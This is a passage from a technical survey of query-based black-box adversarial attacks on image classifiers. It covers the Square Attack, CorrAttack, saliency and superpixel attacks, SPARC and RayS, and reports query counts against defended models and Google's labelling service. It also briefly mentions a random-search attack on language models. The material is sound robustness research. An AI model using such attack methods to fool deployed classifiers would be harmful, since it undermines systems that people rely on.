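Gathering the pixels into a square helps most, cutting the mean from 401 to 153. Using one sign per channel then cuts it to 73. The same change barely helps scattered pixels, presumably because there is no particular reason for distant pixels to need the same sign. Using the same sign in all three channels is too restrictive, since the attacker can then only lighten or darken a square and can't change its hue.

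In the test of squares against rectangles, the attacker drew the two sides of each rectangle independently at random, so only the average area matched the square's. More than half of such rectangles cover less than half the square's area, and some are far larger than the square. The gap between 93 and 73 queries therefore reflects size as well as shape. The filter argument would imply a small gap in any case, given 16 positions against 14.

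The stripes mostly help with easy images. They cut the median number of queries from 26 to 11, but the mean only from 91 to 73. When the attack changes scattered pixels instead of squares, the stripes cut the median from 132 to 48 and leave the mean almost unchanged. Horizontal stripes do slightly worse than vertical ones, with a mean of 83 and a median of 18. Against VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the stripes alone are enough for at least half of the images on which the attack succeeds.

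It is a little surprising that the stripes work after the previous section, because a pattern that can change sign at every column contains a lot of fine detail. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to these stripes. Classifiers can evidently be vulnerable to particular fine patterns as well as broad ones, and an attacker can try one with a single query.

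These results depend little on chance. Over ten runs with different random numbers, the mean number of queries varied by about 2 and the median by about 1.

### How it compares with earlier attacks

The following figures are for untargeted attacks with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Bandits and SignHunter themselves, but copied the Parsimonious attack's results from the paper that introduced it, which covers only Inception v3.

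| | Inception v3: failures | Mean | Median | ResNet-50: failures | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | – | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

SignHunter is the next most efficient attack, but it needs 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average as the Square Attack, depending on the classifier. If anything, these averages slightly understate the difference, because the Square Attack's average includes some hard images on which the other attacks failed.

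The comparison also seems fair to the older attacks. The published code for Bandits had a bug that made it select the wrong images, and Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed it before testing the attack. In their test, Bandits failed on 2.0% of images on VGG-16, compared with 8.4% in the original paper.

Even the worst version in the previous table, with scattered pixels and independent signs, needs fewer queries on ResNet-50 than Bandits (401 compared with 727). Part of the Square Attack's advantage must therefore come from the stripes and from always using the full budget, not from the squares.

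For targeted attacks on Inception v3, with a limit of 100,000 queries, the Square Attack succeeded on every image and took 4,584 queries on average. The Parsimonious attack also always succeeded but took 7,184. The targeted Square Attack has to replace the margin loss with the cross-entropy loss, which takes all the class scores into account. This is because, with 1,000 classes, the target's strongest rival keeps changing, and squares that lower one rival's score may raise another that earlier squares had lowered.

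The Square Attack's l2 results are weaker than its l∞ results. In untargeted l2 attacks on ResNet-50, it fails on 0.7% of images, far fewer than Bandits (6.8%) or SimBA-DCT (12.7%), but it needs a mean of 616 queries, more than eight times its l∞ mean. In targeted l2 attacks on Inception v3, with a limit of 60,000 queries, it fails on 33.5% of images, more than Bandits (24.5%) or SimBA-DCT (25.5%). A targeted l2 attack has to find how much to change each region as well as in which direction, and trying random squares is a slow way to find both.

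### Testing defences that hide gradients

Researchers also use the Square Attack on their own models, where they could compute the gradient, because the gradient can be useless for finding adversarial examples even when many exist. This problem is called gradient masking.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain one way a classifier's gradient can vanish. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 4 and the only other class a score of 0, which translates into probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018. Multiplying all its scores by 100 doesn't change the label it gives any image, so the classifier is no more robust. But the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy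 loss then also becomes exactly zero, and a white-box attacker has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and projected gradient descent (PGD) was ineffective against it. PGD is the standard white-box attack, in which the attacker repeatedly steps along the gradient and brings the image back within the budget. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

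The Square Attack only compares one loss with another, so multiplying the scores by 100 does not stop it. A margin of 4 becomes 400, but a helpful square still lowers it. The attacker needs the raw scores to see this, and a researcher testing a defence has them. An outside attacker who received only the rounded probabilities, 1 and 0, would see no change from one square to the next and could make no more progress than the white-box attacker.

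The table below gives the robust accuracy of three defended models on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Defence | Budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many runs | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on l∞ attacks | l2, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 runs) | 2.4% |
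| Clean Logit Pairing | l∞, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 runs) | 6.1% |
| Logit Squeezing | l∞, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 runs) | 2.6% |

Running PGD once would wrongly suggest that each model withstands attacks on more than 60% of images. Running it thousands of times from different starting points corrects the error for two of the models, but takes much more computation. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested post-averaging, a defence that averages the classifier's output over random points around the image. On ImageNet, with ε at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 76.1% against PGD but 0.4% against the Square Attack.

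Some black-box attacks don't get around masked gradients. On the first model in the table, SimBA left a robust accuracy of 75.8% and SignHunter left 94.9%. SignHunter did badly for a different reason: it spreads its l2 budget evenly, as described earlier.

### Its place in AutoAttack

These failures led Croce and Hein to combine several attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. It consists of two improved versions of PGD, a white-box attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one run of the Square Attack with 5,000 queries. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. The user doesn't set any parameters, so researchers evaluating a new defence can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

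Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The Square Attack adds variety to AutoAttack's set of attacks, because a defence that disrupts gradient-based attacks is unlikely to disrupt random search in the same way. The Square Attack outperformed the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models. AutoAttack as a whole still requires access to the model's gradients, so *Superpixel Attack* (2025) describes it as a white-box attack.

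### Robustly trained models

The best-known defence that has held up under such tests is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models, with ε at 4/255, less than a third of the usual 0.05. The Square Attack's success rate was 79% on an ordinary ResNet-50, 16% on an adversarially trained one, and below 9% on the strongest models.

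| Adversarially trained model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Best other black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

The Square Attack was still by far the most successful black-box attack in this test. It did equally well on ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer that processes images quite differently. This is another sign that the attack doesn't depend on the argument about filters.

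AutoAttack's results show that the Square Attack missed many images that an attacker could have changed successfully within the budget. Some of these misses may be due to the settings, since Djilani and colleagues allowed only 1,000 queries and started with p = 0.8. Under the published schedule, the squares on a 224-pixel image would start 200 pixels wide and still be 13 pixels wide when the queries ran out. With 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on 99.7% of images on an ordinary ResNet-50 at the same ε, compared with 79% for Djilani and colleagues. A longer run with smaller squares would probably find more adversarial examples on the robust models too, but it would be unlikely to exceed AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack.

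One explanation for why the attack is less effective against the strongest models is that adversarial training leaves fewer images with an adversarial example inside the budget, and makes the remaining examples harder to find by chance. Djilani and colleagues suggest instead that these models have decision boundaries unlike those of the substitute model, but this can't explain the Square Attack's results because it doesn't use a substitute.

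An attacker with good substitutes can now do better against such models. The ensemble attack described earlier, which fooled Google's image-labelling service, succeeded against Swin-L on only 1.3% of images when its substitutes were ordinary models. When the substitutes included robustly trained models, it succeeded on 12.6%, more than the Square Attack.

### Other ways of searching

*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) describes an attack that uses random squares against language models instead of image classifiers. The attacker sees no scores. They propose a square as before, but ask the model to compare the old image with the new one, and discard the square if the answer doesn't favour the change.

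In image classification, the Square Attack remembers only one image as it searches, but it far outperforms more sophisticated general-purpose optimisers applied to individual pixels. Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven of these optimisers, allowing each up to 250,000 candidate images per run. On ImageNet with ε at 0.01, none succeeded. At 0.1, twice the usual limit, most succeeded on between 50% and 90% of images. These tests used a different classifier, ResNet-18, so this is only a rough comparison with the Square Attack, but the gap is very large.

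Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, first released in June 2025. In consensus-based optimisation, the attacker keeps a group of candidate images instead of one. They compute a weighted average of the group, giving more weight to candidates with a lower loss, and move every candidate towards it. They also add random noise to each candidate, with more noise for those further from the average, so that the group keeps exploring until the candidates converge.

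Roith and colleagues first described each perturbation as 50 squares on top of fixed stripes, and used the optimiser to adjust the position and size of each square but not the colours. This failed on 20.9% of images on Inception v3 and 9.5% on ResNet-50. They then applied the optimiser to the whole image and replaced its usual noise with random squares, which greatly improved the results.

| | Inception v3: failures | Mean | Median | ResNet-50: failures | Mean | Median |
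|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 50 adjustable squares | 20.9% | 380 | 20 | 9.5% | 293 | 10 |
| Consensus, random squares as noise | 1.2% | 227 | 30 | 0.0% | 96 | 10 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

The Square Attack's figures come from the original paper, which may have used different images, so a gap of 20 or 30 queries is not decisive. Still, keeping and averaging ten candidates brought no clear benefit over keeping one. The kind of change the attacker proposed mattered much more. When Roith and colleagues used the same optimiser with a coarse image enlarged to full size instead of random squares, it took 417 queries on Inception v3 and 250 on ResNet-50.

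Consensus-based optimisation and the Square Attack performed almost equally well against a well-known adversarially trained MNIST model. With up to a million queries per image, consensus-based optimisation reduced the model's robust accuracy to 88.53% and the Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%. The consensus method searched over individual pixels in this test, which is more practical on MNIST because its images are only 28 pixels wide.

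## Can an attack predict which image regions are worth changing?

The Square Attack places its squares at random, so it uses many queries on changes that don't help. An attacker could use fewer by predicting which regions matter, either from the results of earlier queries, as in CorrAttack, or from the image itself, by finding its main object or following its outlines.

*CORRATTACK* (Huang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) treats the attack as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each block is a machine, and each pull uses one query. A gambler who noticed that neighbouring machines have similar payouts could skip most of the bad ones.

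### Predicting a gain from earlier gains

CorrAttack uses a grid of blocks, as the Parsimonious attack does, and treats each colour channel separately. The attacker first sets every block to +ε or −ε at random. In each trial, the attacker flips one block's sign and measures how far the margin loss falls. This drop is the block's gain.

Each block has four features: its row, its column, its colour channel and a number that summarises its pixels in the original picture. This number is the block's value for the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of pixel values that varies most from block to block. Two patches of blue sky would get nearly the same number, while a patch of fur would probably get a different one.

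The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that blocks with similar features have similar gains. For an untried block, it gives a predicted gain μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. If gains average zero, the formulas are:

μ = kᵀK⁻¹g

σ² = k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here g lists the gains measured so far, K holds the covariances among the tested blocks, k holds the covariances between the untried block and each tested one, and k₀ is the variance of a gain before any measurement.

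Suppose the attacker has tested two blocks in the same row and colour channel, starting from the same image each time. Flipping block A, in column 1, lowered the margin loss by 2 hundredths. Flipping block B, in column 4, raised it by 1 hundredth. Suppose also that gains have a standard deviation of 1 hundredth, and that the correlation between two blocks halves with each column of distance. Block C, in column 2, then has a correlation of 0.5 with A and 0.25 with B, while A and B have a correlation of 0.125 with each other. The formula gives A's gain a weight of 10/21 and B's a weight of 4/21:

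μ = (10 × 2 + 4 × (−1)) / 21 ≈ 0.76

σ² = 1 − (0.5 × 10/21 + 0.25 × 4/21) ≈ 0.71, so σ ≈ 0.85

An attacker who always picked the block with the highest μ would stay close to their early successes. CorrAttack instead picks the block with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the block's gain would beat the best gain on record, counting zero whenever it falls short:

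EI = σ × (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)), where γ = (μ − best gain so far) / σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. The best gain so far is 2.

| Untried block | Predicted gain μ | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, column 2 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.027 |
| D, column 3 | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.002 |
| E, far from both | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.008 |

The attacker tries C next because it lies beside the block that worked. E ranks above D mainly because the attacker knows less about E, so changing E has a better chance of working very well.

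If the flip lowers the loss, the attacker keeps it. When every block's expected improvement is below 0.0001, the attacker splits each block into four and fits a new Gaussian process to the smaller blocks. Most attacks end while the blocks are still large.

### Why old measurements expire

Each flip the attack keeps changes the image, so the gains measured earlier no longer describe it exactly. Moving block b by a step η changes the measured effect of block a by roughly η² times the curvature of the loss between the two blocks, meaning how strongly the gradient at a depends on the pixels at b. In a convolutional network, this dependence is mostly local. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of every 8 by 8 block of one picture on ResNet-50, changed one block, and measured them all again. The values changed near that block and stayed almost the same in most other places.

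After keeping a flip, the attacker therefore discards the samples from nearby blocks. The cut-off distance is one block for blocks 32 or 16 pixels wide, two blocks for those 8 or 4 pixels wide, and three for those 2 pixels wide. If the flip fails, the image stays the same, so the attacker keeps all the samples and adds the failed one.

Small changes from distant flips also add up, so the attacker drops the oldest sample once the number of stored samples exceeds 9% of the number of blocks. On the first grid, which has 147 blocks for a 224 by 224 image, the attacker begins with about four samples and never uses more than about 13, so the predictions are based on very little data.

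Huang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. A transformer can link distant parts of an image directly, so a single flip might make more of the old samples unreliable.

### What the predictions save

Huang and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. They drew 1,000 images and skipped those the classifier already got wrong. CorrAttack and the Parsimonious attack both started with blocks 32 pixels wide. Each cell below gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

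| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Parsimonious | 100%, 365 | 99.73%, 432 | 100%, 387 |
| Untargeted, CorrAttack | 100%, 130 | 100%, 150 | 100%, 113 |
| Targeted, Parsimonious | 76.28%, 3,229 | 64.88%, 3,403 | 75.09%, 3,246 |
| Targeted, CorrAttack | 98.07%, 2,191 | 96.39%, 2,531 | 99.41%, 2,019 |

In untargeted attacks, CorrAttack needs about a third as many queries as the Parsimonious attack. The mean query counts for targeted attacks look closer, but the Parsimonious attack failed on many images that CorrAttack solved. If the means cover only successful attacks, as is usual, counting each failure on ResNet-50 as 10,000 queries gives means of about 2,800 for CorrAttack and 5,700 for the Parsimonious attack.

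Prediction doesn't help every kind of search this much. A second version of CorrAttack uses the same Gaussian process but moves a block by a small step of 0.03, and spends two queries to find out which direction is better. It took 419 queries on ResNet-50, hardly fewer than the Parsimonious attack. The version in the table flips signs at full strength, as the Parsimonious attack does, so most of its lead over that attack probably does come from the predictions. (The two also start differently, since the Parsimonious attack begins with every block at −ε.)

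The prediction depends mostly on a block's position. When Huang and colleagues removed the number describing each block's pixels, the targeted attack needed 2,682 queries instead of 2,531 on ResNet-50. The increase was 2% on VGG-16 and 9% on DenseNet-121. CorrAttack's advantage was smaller on a hardened ImageNet model than on ordinary models. It succeeded on 79% of images with 1,036 queries on average, while the Parsimonious attack succeeded on 73% with 1,529.

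CorrAttack was also tested on Google's commercial image-labelling service, where the goal was to remove the top label from the service's answer within 500 queries. It succeeded on eight of ten images with a mean of 155 queries, and the Parsimonious attack succeeded on seven with a mean of 235. NAttack, which learns a distribution of promising perturbations, also succeeded on seven and needed slightly fewer queries than CorrAttack (142). Because the test used only ten images, CorrAttack's higher success rate comes from a single image.

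The predictions take computing time. CorrAttack needed 0.11 to 0.15 seconds per query on a workstation with one graphics card, or 15 to 20 seconds per image. This is slow compared with the 30 requests per second that Google allows by default, but it hardly matters for an attack of 150 queries. Earlier attacks based on Gaussian processes were much slower because they modelled the loss as a function of the whole perturbation, which has 6,912 values, instead of CorrAttack's four features. One of them, BayesOpt, took more than two hours per image on ResNet-50 and needed 214 queries on average, compared with 96 for CorrAttack on the same 20 images.

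Huang and colleagues didn't test the Square Attack, and there seems to be no published comparison of it with their attack. Their query counts can't be compared with those of Andriushchenko and colleagues, because the two groups got different results for the same attack on ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues measured 433 queries for Bandits, while Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 727. It remains unknown whether choosing blocks carefully from a grid works better than placing squares at random anywhere in the image.

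A hybrid of the two approaches could learn where to put the Square Attack's squares. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a trained version of the Square Attack, but its networks choose only the size and colour of each square, and the position is still random.

*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses a substitute classifier's loss as the Gaussian process's initial prediction, so the process only has to model how the target differs from the substitute. On CIFAR-10, the attack always succeeded and needed fewer than 20 queries on average.

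However, a poor substitute can make the attack worse. If the two losses were unrelated random functions of equal size, their difference would typically be about 1.4 times as large as the target's loss, and therefore harder to learn. Cheng and colleagues multiply the substitute's loss by an adjustable weight, so that a useless substitute has almost no effect.

### Searching only the main object

*Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) predicts the important region before making any queries. It runs the image through a separate neural network that finds the object a viewer would notice first. The network gives each pixel a score from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change only the pixels that score at least 0.1. In the paper's tests, this region covered roughly a third of the image.

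The attack starts from the unchanged picture and leaves most pixels alone:

1. Divide the image, resized to 256 by 256, into blocks 16 pixels wide, and keep only the parts inside the salient region.
2. Test each block at +ε and at −ε, and rank the blocks by how much they help.
3. Apply the best block if it improves on the best result so far, then cut it into four and test flipping the sign of each quarter.
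4. Continue with the best quarter in the same way, down to single pixels if necessary. When no smaller piece helps, go back and try the next-best block.
5. If the attack has still not succeeded after all the blocks, start again with blocks half as wide.

Dai and colleagues mainly aimed to make the changes harder to see (covered in a later section), but they also tested how much the salient region helps the search, using Inception v3 with ε at 0.05. On 1,000 images, the attack averaged 1,958 queries inside the salient region, 24% fewer than the 2,563 it took across the whole image. The success rate also fell, from 95.5% to 93.6%, so some of this reduction may have come from failing on a few hard images. The search order affected the success rate far more. A simpler greedy search in the same region succeeded on only 56% of images, even with the best of four block sizes.

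They also restricted two older attacks to the salient region and compared success rates on 10,000 images.

| | Whole image, 3,000 queries | Salient region, 3,000 queries | Whole image, 10,000 queries | Salient region, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 98.3% | 87.5% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Parsimonious | 92.4% | 88.9% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| Saliency Attack | – | 84.3% | – | 92.4% |

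Both attacks succeeded less often within 3,000 queries when restricted to the salient region, and the Square Attack's success rate fell by almost 11 percentage points. This suggests that pixels outside the region also matter. Part of the reason for the drop is that under an l∞ limit, an attacker who may change only a third of the pixels can make only about a third of the total change. The Saliency Attack changed even fewer pixels, just 3.4% in its successful runs with the 10,000-query limit. Its success rate is the lowest in the table, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it uses more queries than attacks on the whole image.

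### Using a substitute model's attention

A network trained to find noticeable objects may pick out something that the classifier ignores. The attacker can instead use a substitute classifier and find which parts of the image contributed most to its prediction. A class activation map shows this by summing the substitute's internal feature maps, each weighted by its importance for the class.

*PICA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) takes such a map from SqueezeNet, a small network. It then drops every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the remaining pixels in a population of 50 candidate images to lower the probability of the correct class and keep the l2 norm small.

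On 100 ImageNet pictures, PICA reduced the accuracy of ResNet-101 from 85% to 0%, while the same kind of search over the whole image reduced it to 7%. On Inception v3, accuracy fell from 83% to 2% with the map and to 18% without it. Wang and colleagues allowed 10,000 evaluations per image and reported no query counts for successful attacks, so their test doesn't show how quickly PICA succeeds.

The checkerboard only halves the number of unknowns, which is a much smaller saving than blocks give.

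*Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies Grad-CAM, a variant of class activation mapping, to the substitute and selects the pixels that score above the map's average. It then runs a few steps of a white-box attack on the substitute, changing only those pixels, and continues from the resulting image by querying the target. The table shows what each step saved in attacks on ResNet-50, using a VGG-16 substitute and 410 pictures collected from the web.

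| | Mean queries, random search | Mean queries, gradient estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 452 | 35,770 |
| Important region only | 405 | 19,124 |
| Important region and head start | 223 | 8,377 |

Restricting the attack to the region by itself saved only 10% of the queries in random search, but almost half in gradient estimation, because gradient estimation has to measure every group of pixels in the area it covers. Most of the saving in random search came from the head start, which uses the substitute's gradient as well as its map. The random search changed scattered pixels by large amounts instead of keeping to an l∞ limit, so its query counts aren't comparable with those at ε = 0.05.

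Xiang and colleagues also tested how good the substitute has to be. They attacked a cat-and-dog classifier that was 92.2% accurate, using substitutes they had trained on different numbers of pictures.

| Training pictures per class | Substitute's accuracy | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.4% | 79% | 426 |
| 100 | 77.2% | 98% | 204 |
| 1,000 | 86.4% | 99% | 106 |
| 5,000 | 88.6% | 100% | 71 |
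| No substitute, whole image | – | 99% | 445 |

A substitute trained on 200 pictures in total halves the number of queries. A substitute that does little better than chance saves almost no queries and makes a fifth of the attacks fail. The test covers an easy task with two classes, and the target and the substitutes were versions of the same network family, which probably helped.

In the ResNet-50 test, choosing regions with a semantic segmentation model, which labels every pixel by the object it belongs to, took slightly fewer queries than choosing them with Grad-CAM (376 instead of 405). But training such a model requires pictures with every pixel labelled, which cost much more to make than pictures with one label each. An attacker can download a ready-made model for everyday photographs, but may not find one for medical scans or factory parts.

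### Blocks that follow the picture

*Superpixel Attack* uses image content to group pixels, on the assumption that pixels of similar colour should change together. It doesn't predict which regions matter most. A grid block at the edge of a cat may contain both fur and carpet, but a superpixel's outline follows colours and edges, so it will mostly contain one or the other.

The attacker computes the superpixels with SLIC, a standard method. It places starting points at equal distances across the image and assigns each pixel to a nearby point, based on both colour difference and distance. A high weight on distance produces squares, and a low weight produces ragged regions of nearly uniform colour.

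The researchers varied this weight to find the best compromise, attacking an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the same search procedure and 500-query limit each time. Regions that were both compact and uniform in colour gave the highest success rates. This test matters because the full attack also uses a new search procedure, so its lead over older attacks doesn't by itself show that superpixels help.

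The search uses SignHunter's rule for deciding which flips to keep. After flipping the whole image, the attacker flips superpixels in random order, whereas SignHunter flips pieces of a list. The first round has up to 12 regions, four superpixels in each of the three colour channels, and later rounds have up to 48, 192 and 768. If SLIC returns the maximum number of superpixels each time, an attacker limited to 1,000 queries runs out near the end of the round with 768 regions. In that round, a superpixel covers about 196 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the same area as a 14 by 14 square.

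The tests covered 19 ImageNet models, nearly all trained to resist attacks, and used 5,000 images with ε at 4/255. The table shows the share of images that four of these models mislabelled after 1,000 queries.

| Model | Parsimonious | SignHunter | Square Attack | Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 80.8% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 52.5% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
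| Robust ViT-B (a transformer) | 31.0% | 28.8% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Robust Swin-L | 28.2% | 25.9% | 27.4% | 29.9% |

The Superpixel Attack did best on all 19 models, beating the strongest older attack on each by an average of 2.1 percentage points. With only 100 queries, it led by an average of 1.65 points, but SignHunter beat it on the ordinary ResNet-50.

These percentages include images that the model mislabelled before the attack began, which is why the figures for Swin-L look so high. Djilani and colleagues found that the Square Attack fooled the same type of model on only 8.7% of images at this ε. The mislabelled images are the same for every attack, so they don't affect the differences between attacks, but they make those differences look less important. If the Square Attack changed the label of fewer than one image in ten, a lead of 2.5 points means that the Superpixel Attack fooled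 Swin-L on at least a quarter more images.

The researchers ran each attack with a single random seed, so a two-point lead on one model could be partly luck, but it is unlikely to appear on all 19 by chance. Computing the superpixels takes less time than running the classifier, and only a tiny share of the total time over 1,000 queries. It also needs no trained model, so superpixels are the least computationally demanding way to use the picture's content.

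According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), an attack that uses more superpixels tends to be more effective, but its perturbation is less robust. Larger uniform regions can better withstand defences that process the image before classifying it.

### Measuring importance by hiding regions

*SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, presented at the ESANN conference on neural networks in April 2026) scores each superpixel by how much it matters to the target itself. The attacker hides a random selection of superpixels, queries the target with the remaining picture, and repeats this with other selections. A superpixel's score is the average probability of the original class over the pictures in which it stayed visible. If the "cat" probability is high whenever the cat's face is visible, the face gets a high score. The attack needs no substitute or saliency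 model, but the masked pictures require extra queries, which the paper includes in its totals.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker divides a fixed total change among the superpixels in proportion to their importance, and spreads each share evenly over the superpixel's pixels. They apply these changes to about 5% of the superpixels at a time, starting with the most important, until the label changes. If that fails, they make stronger changes to the top 5%. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead uses the differences between the original and pictures of the target class as possible directions of change, and adds new directions when progress stops.

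Ho and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 correctly classified images. BABIES-DCT, in the table below, searches over wave patterns, and EigenBA was the most query-efficient of the older attacks.

| | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Mean l2 norm | Targeted success | Mean queries | Mean l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 2.62 | 65.7% | 1,614 | 0.48 |
| EigenBA | 98.6% | 383 | 3.62 | 80.6% | 2,730 | 7.93 |
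| Square Attack | 92.9% | 1,100 | 5.0 | 78.0% | 16,746 | 3.0 |
| BABIES-DCT | 87.9% | 1,907 | 5.0 | 99.2% | 9,429 | 12.0 |

An average of 72 queries, including the masked pictures, is very low for an l2 attack, but the table's comparison with the Square Attack is weak for two reasons. The Square Attack's untargeted success rate and query count are exactly those that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for an l2 budget of 5, so Ho and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the attack on their own images. The Square Attack also always uses its full budget, so its norm of 5.0 doesn't show how small a change would have worked.

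Ho and colleagues' comparison with other superpixel and saliency attacks has similar problems. They list a success rate of 87.5% for the Saliency Attack, but Dai and colleagues report that number for successes that also passed a visibility test, with a limit of 30,000 queries. The plain success rate in that run was 94.8%. The 87.2% listed for the Superpixel Attack is close to its result on the ordinary ResNet-50, a different classifier, with an l∞ limit. SPARC may well be better than both attacks, but showing this would require a test on the same images with the same limits.

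In targeted attacks, SPARC made much smaller changes and used fewer queries than the other methods, but it failed on more than a third of the images. If its mean of 1,614 queries covers only successes, it leaves out the hardest images. Knowing which regions support the current label evidently helps an attacker remove that label more than it helps them produce a particular new one.

### When the background matters

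Restricting the search to the main object assumes that the classifier's prediction depends mostly on that object. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, ResNet-50 still recognised a husky after they removed the photograph's background, and classified the background alone as a cockatoo. But changing the background may still fool a classifier that can recognise the object without it.

Dai and colleagues tested this by allowing their attack to change only pixels outside the salient region. It still succeeded on 78.2% of images, with an average of 3,128 queries. Xiang and colleagues ran a similar test on Inception v3, using Grad-CAM to separate important pixels from unimportant ones. Their random search succeeded on 61% of animal pictures when it changed the unimportant region and 86% when it changed the important one. On the pictures where both attacks succeeded, it took 783 queries in the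 unimportant region and 412 in the important one.

When Xiang and colleagues let the search change only a randomly chosen fifth of each animal picture, it still succeeded on 81% of the pictures. On pictures where the attack succeeded with either region, it needed 827 queries in the random region and 552 in the region predicted to be important. Predicting the region therefore reduced the number of queries by about a third but made only a small difference to the number of successes.

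A fixed mask is riskier when the classifier relies on scenery. A picture of a seashore may have no main object, and a saliency network might select a passing boat. An attacker who can change only the boat can't recover from this mistake, however many queries they have. CorrAttack can try any block, so a wrong prediction wastes a few queries but doesn't rule out any blocks. SPARC's importance scores come from the target classifier, so they should be high for the sea or the sand if the classifier relies on them.

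*ColorFD* (2026) describes attacks on systems that detect objects in satellite and aerial images. Searching for the key regions of each target worked well but took many queries. The researchers got competitive success rates with far fewer queries by using regions that tend to matter for a whole category of object.

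## Do block attacks work when the model returns only a label?

Block attacks work without scores, but the attacker needs to minimise something other than the margin loss. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, by Park, Miller and McLaughlin, describes the attacker's view as a step function, which is −1 where the classifier gives the correct label and +1 where it doesn't. A small change to the image affects the answer only right beside the decision boundary, the surface on which the predicted label changes, so the answer rarely shows whether a change helped. Label-only attackers therefore usually start with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however distorted, and bring it closer to the original.

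### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The attacker chooses a direction d, which sets how each pixel value moves relative to the others, and follows it until the label changes:

g(d) = the smallest r at which the classifier mislabels x + r × d

The label stays the same over large areas of the input space, but g(d), the distance to the decision boundary in direction d, usually changes gradually with d. The attacker can therefore use g(d) in place of the missing score and search for the direction where it is smallest. The attack succeeds when the perturbation fits within the budget ε.

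Measuring g(d) takes a binary search. The attacker queries the midpoint between a distance that leaves the label unchanged and one that changes it, then repeats this in whichever half contains the boundary. Ten queries narrow a range of 0 to 1 to a width of about 0.001. A score-based attacker needs only one query to evaluate the same direction.

Some attacks estimate the gradient of g. At each step of Sign-OPT, the attacker nudges d in about 200 random ways and uses one query per nudge to learn only whether the boundary came nearer. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) speeds up this kind of search with momentum under the l2 norm. Under the l∞ norm, flipping blocks has worked better than estimating the gradient.

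### RayS, step by step

Like the Parsimonious attack, *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) relies on the observation that the best l∞ perturbations mostly change pixel values by +ε or −ε. It searches only directions made of signs, so every pixel value changes by +r or −r, where r is the l∞ size of the perturbation.

1. Give every pixel value the same sign and find the distance to the boundary by binary search.
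2. Cut the list of signs into two blocks and flip all the signs in one of them.
3. Query the image at the best distance so far, but in the new direction. If the label is still correct, discard the flip.
4. If the label is wrong, run a binary search between zero and the best distance, then keep the flip and its new distance.
5. After trying every block, cut each one in half and repeat. Stop when the distance is at most ε.

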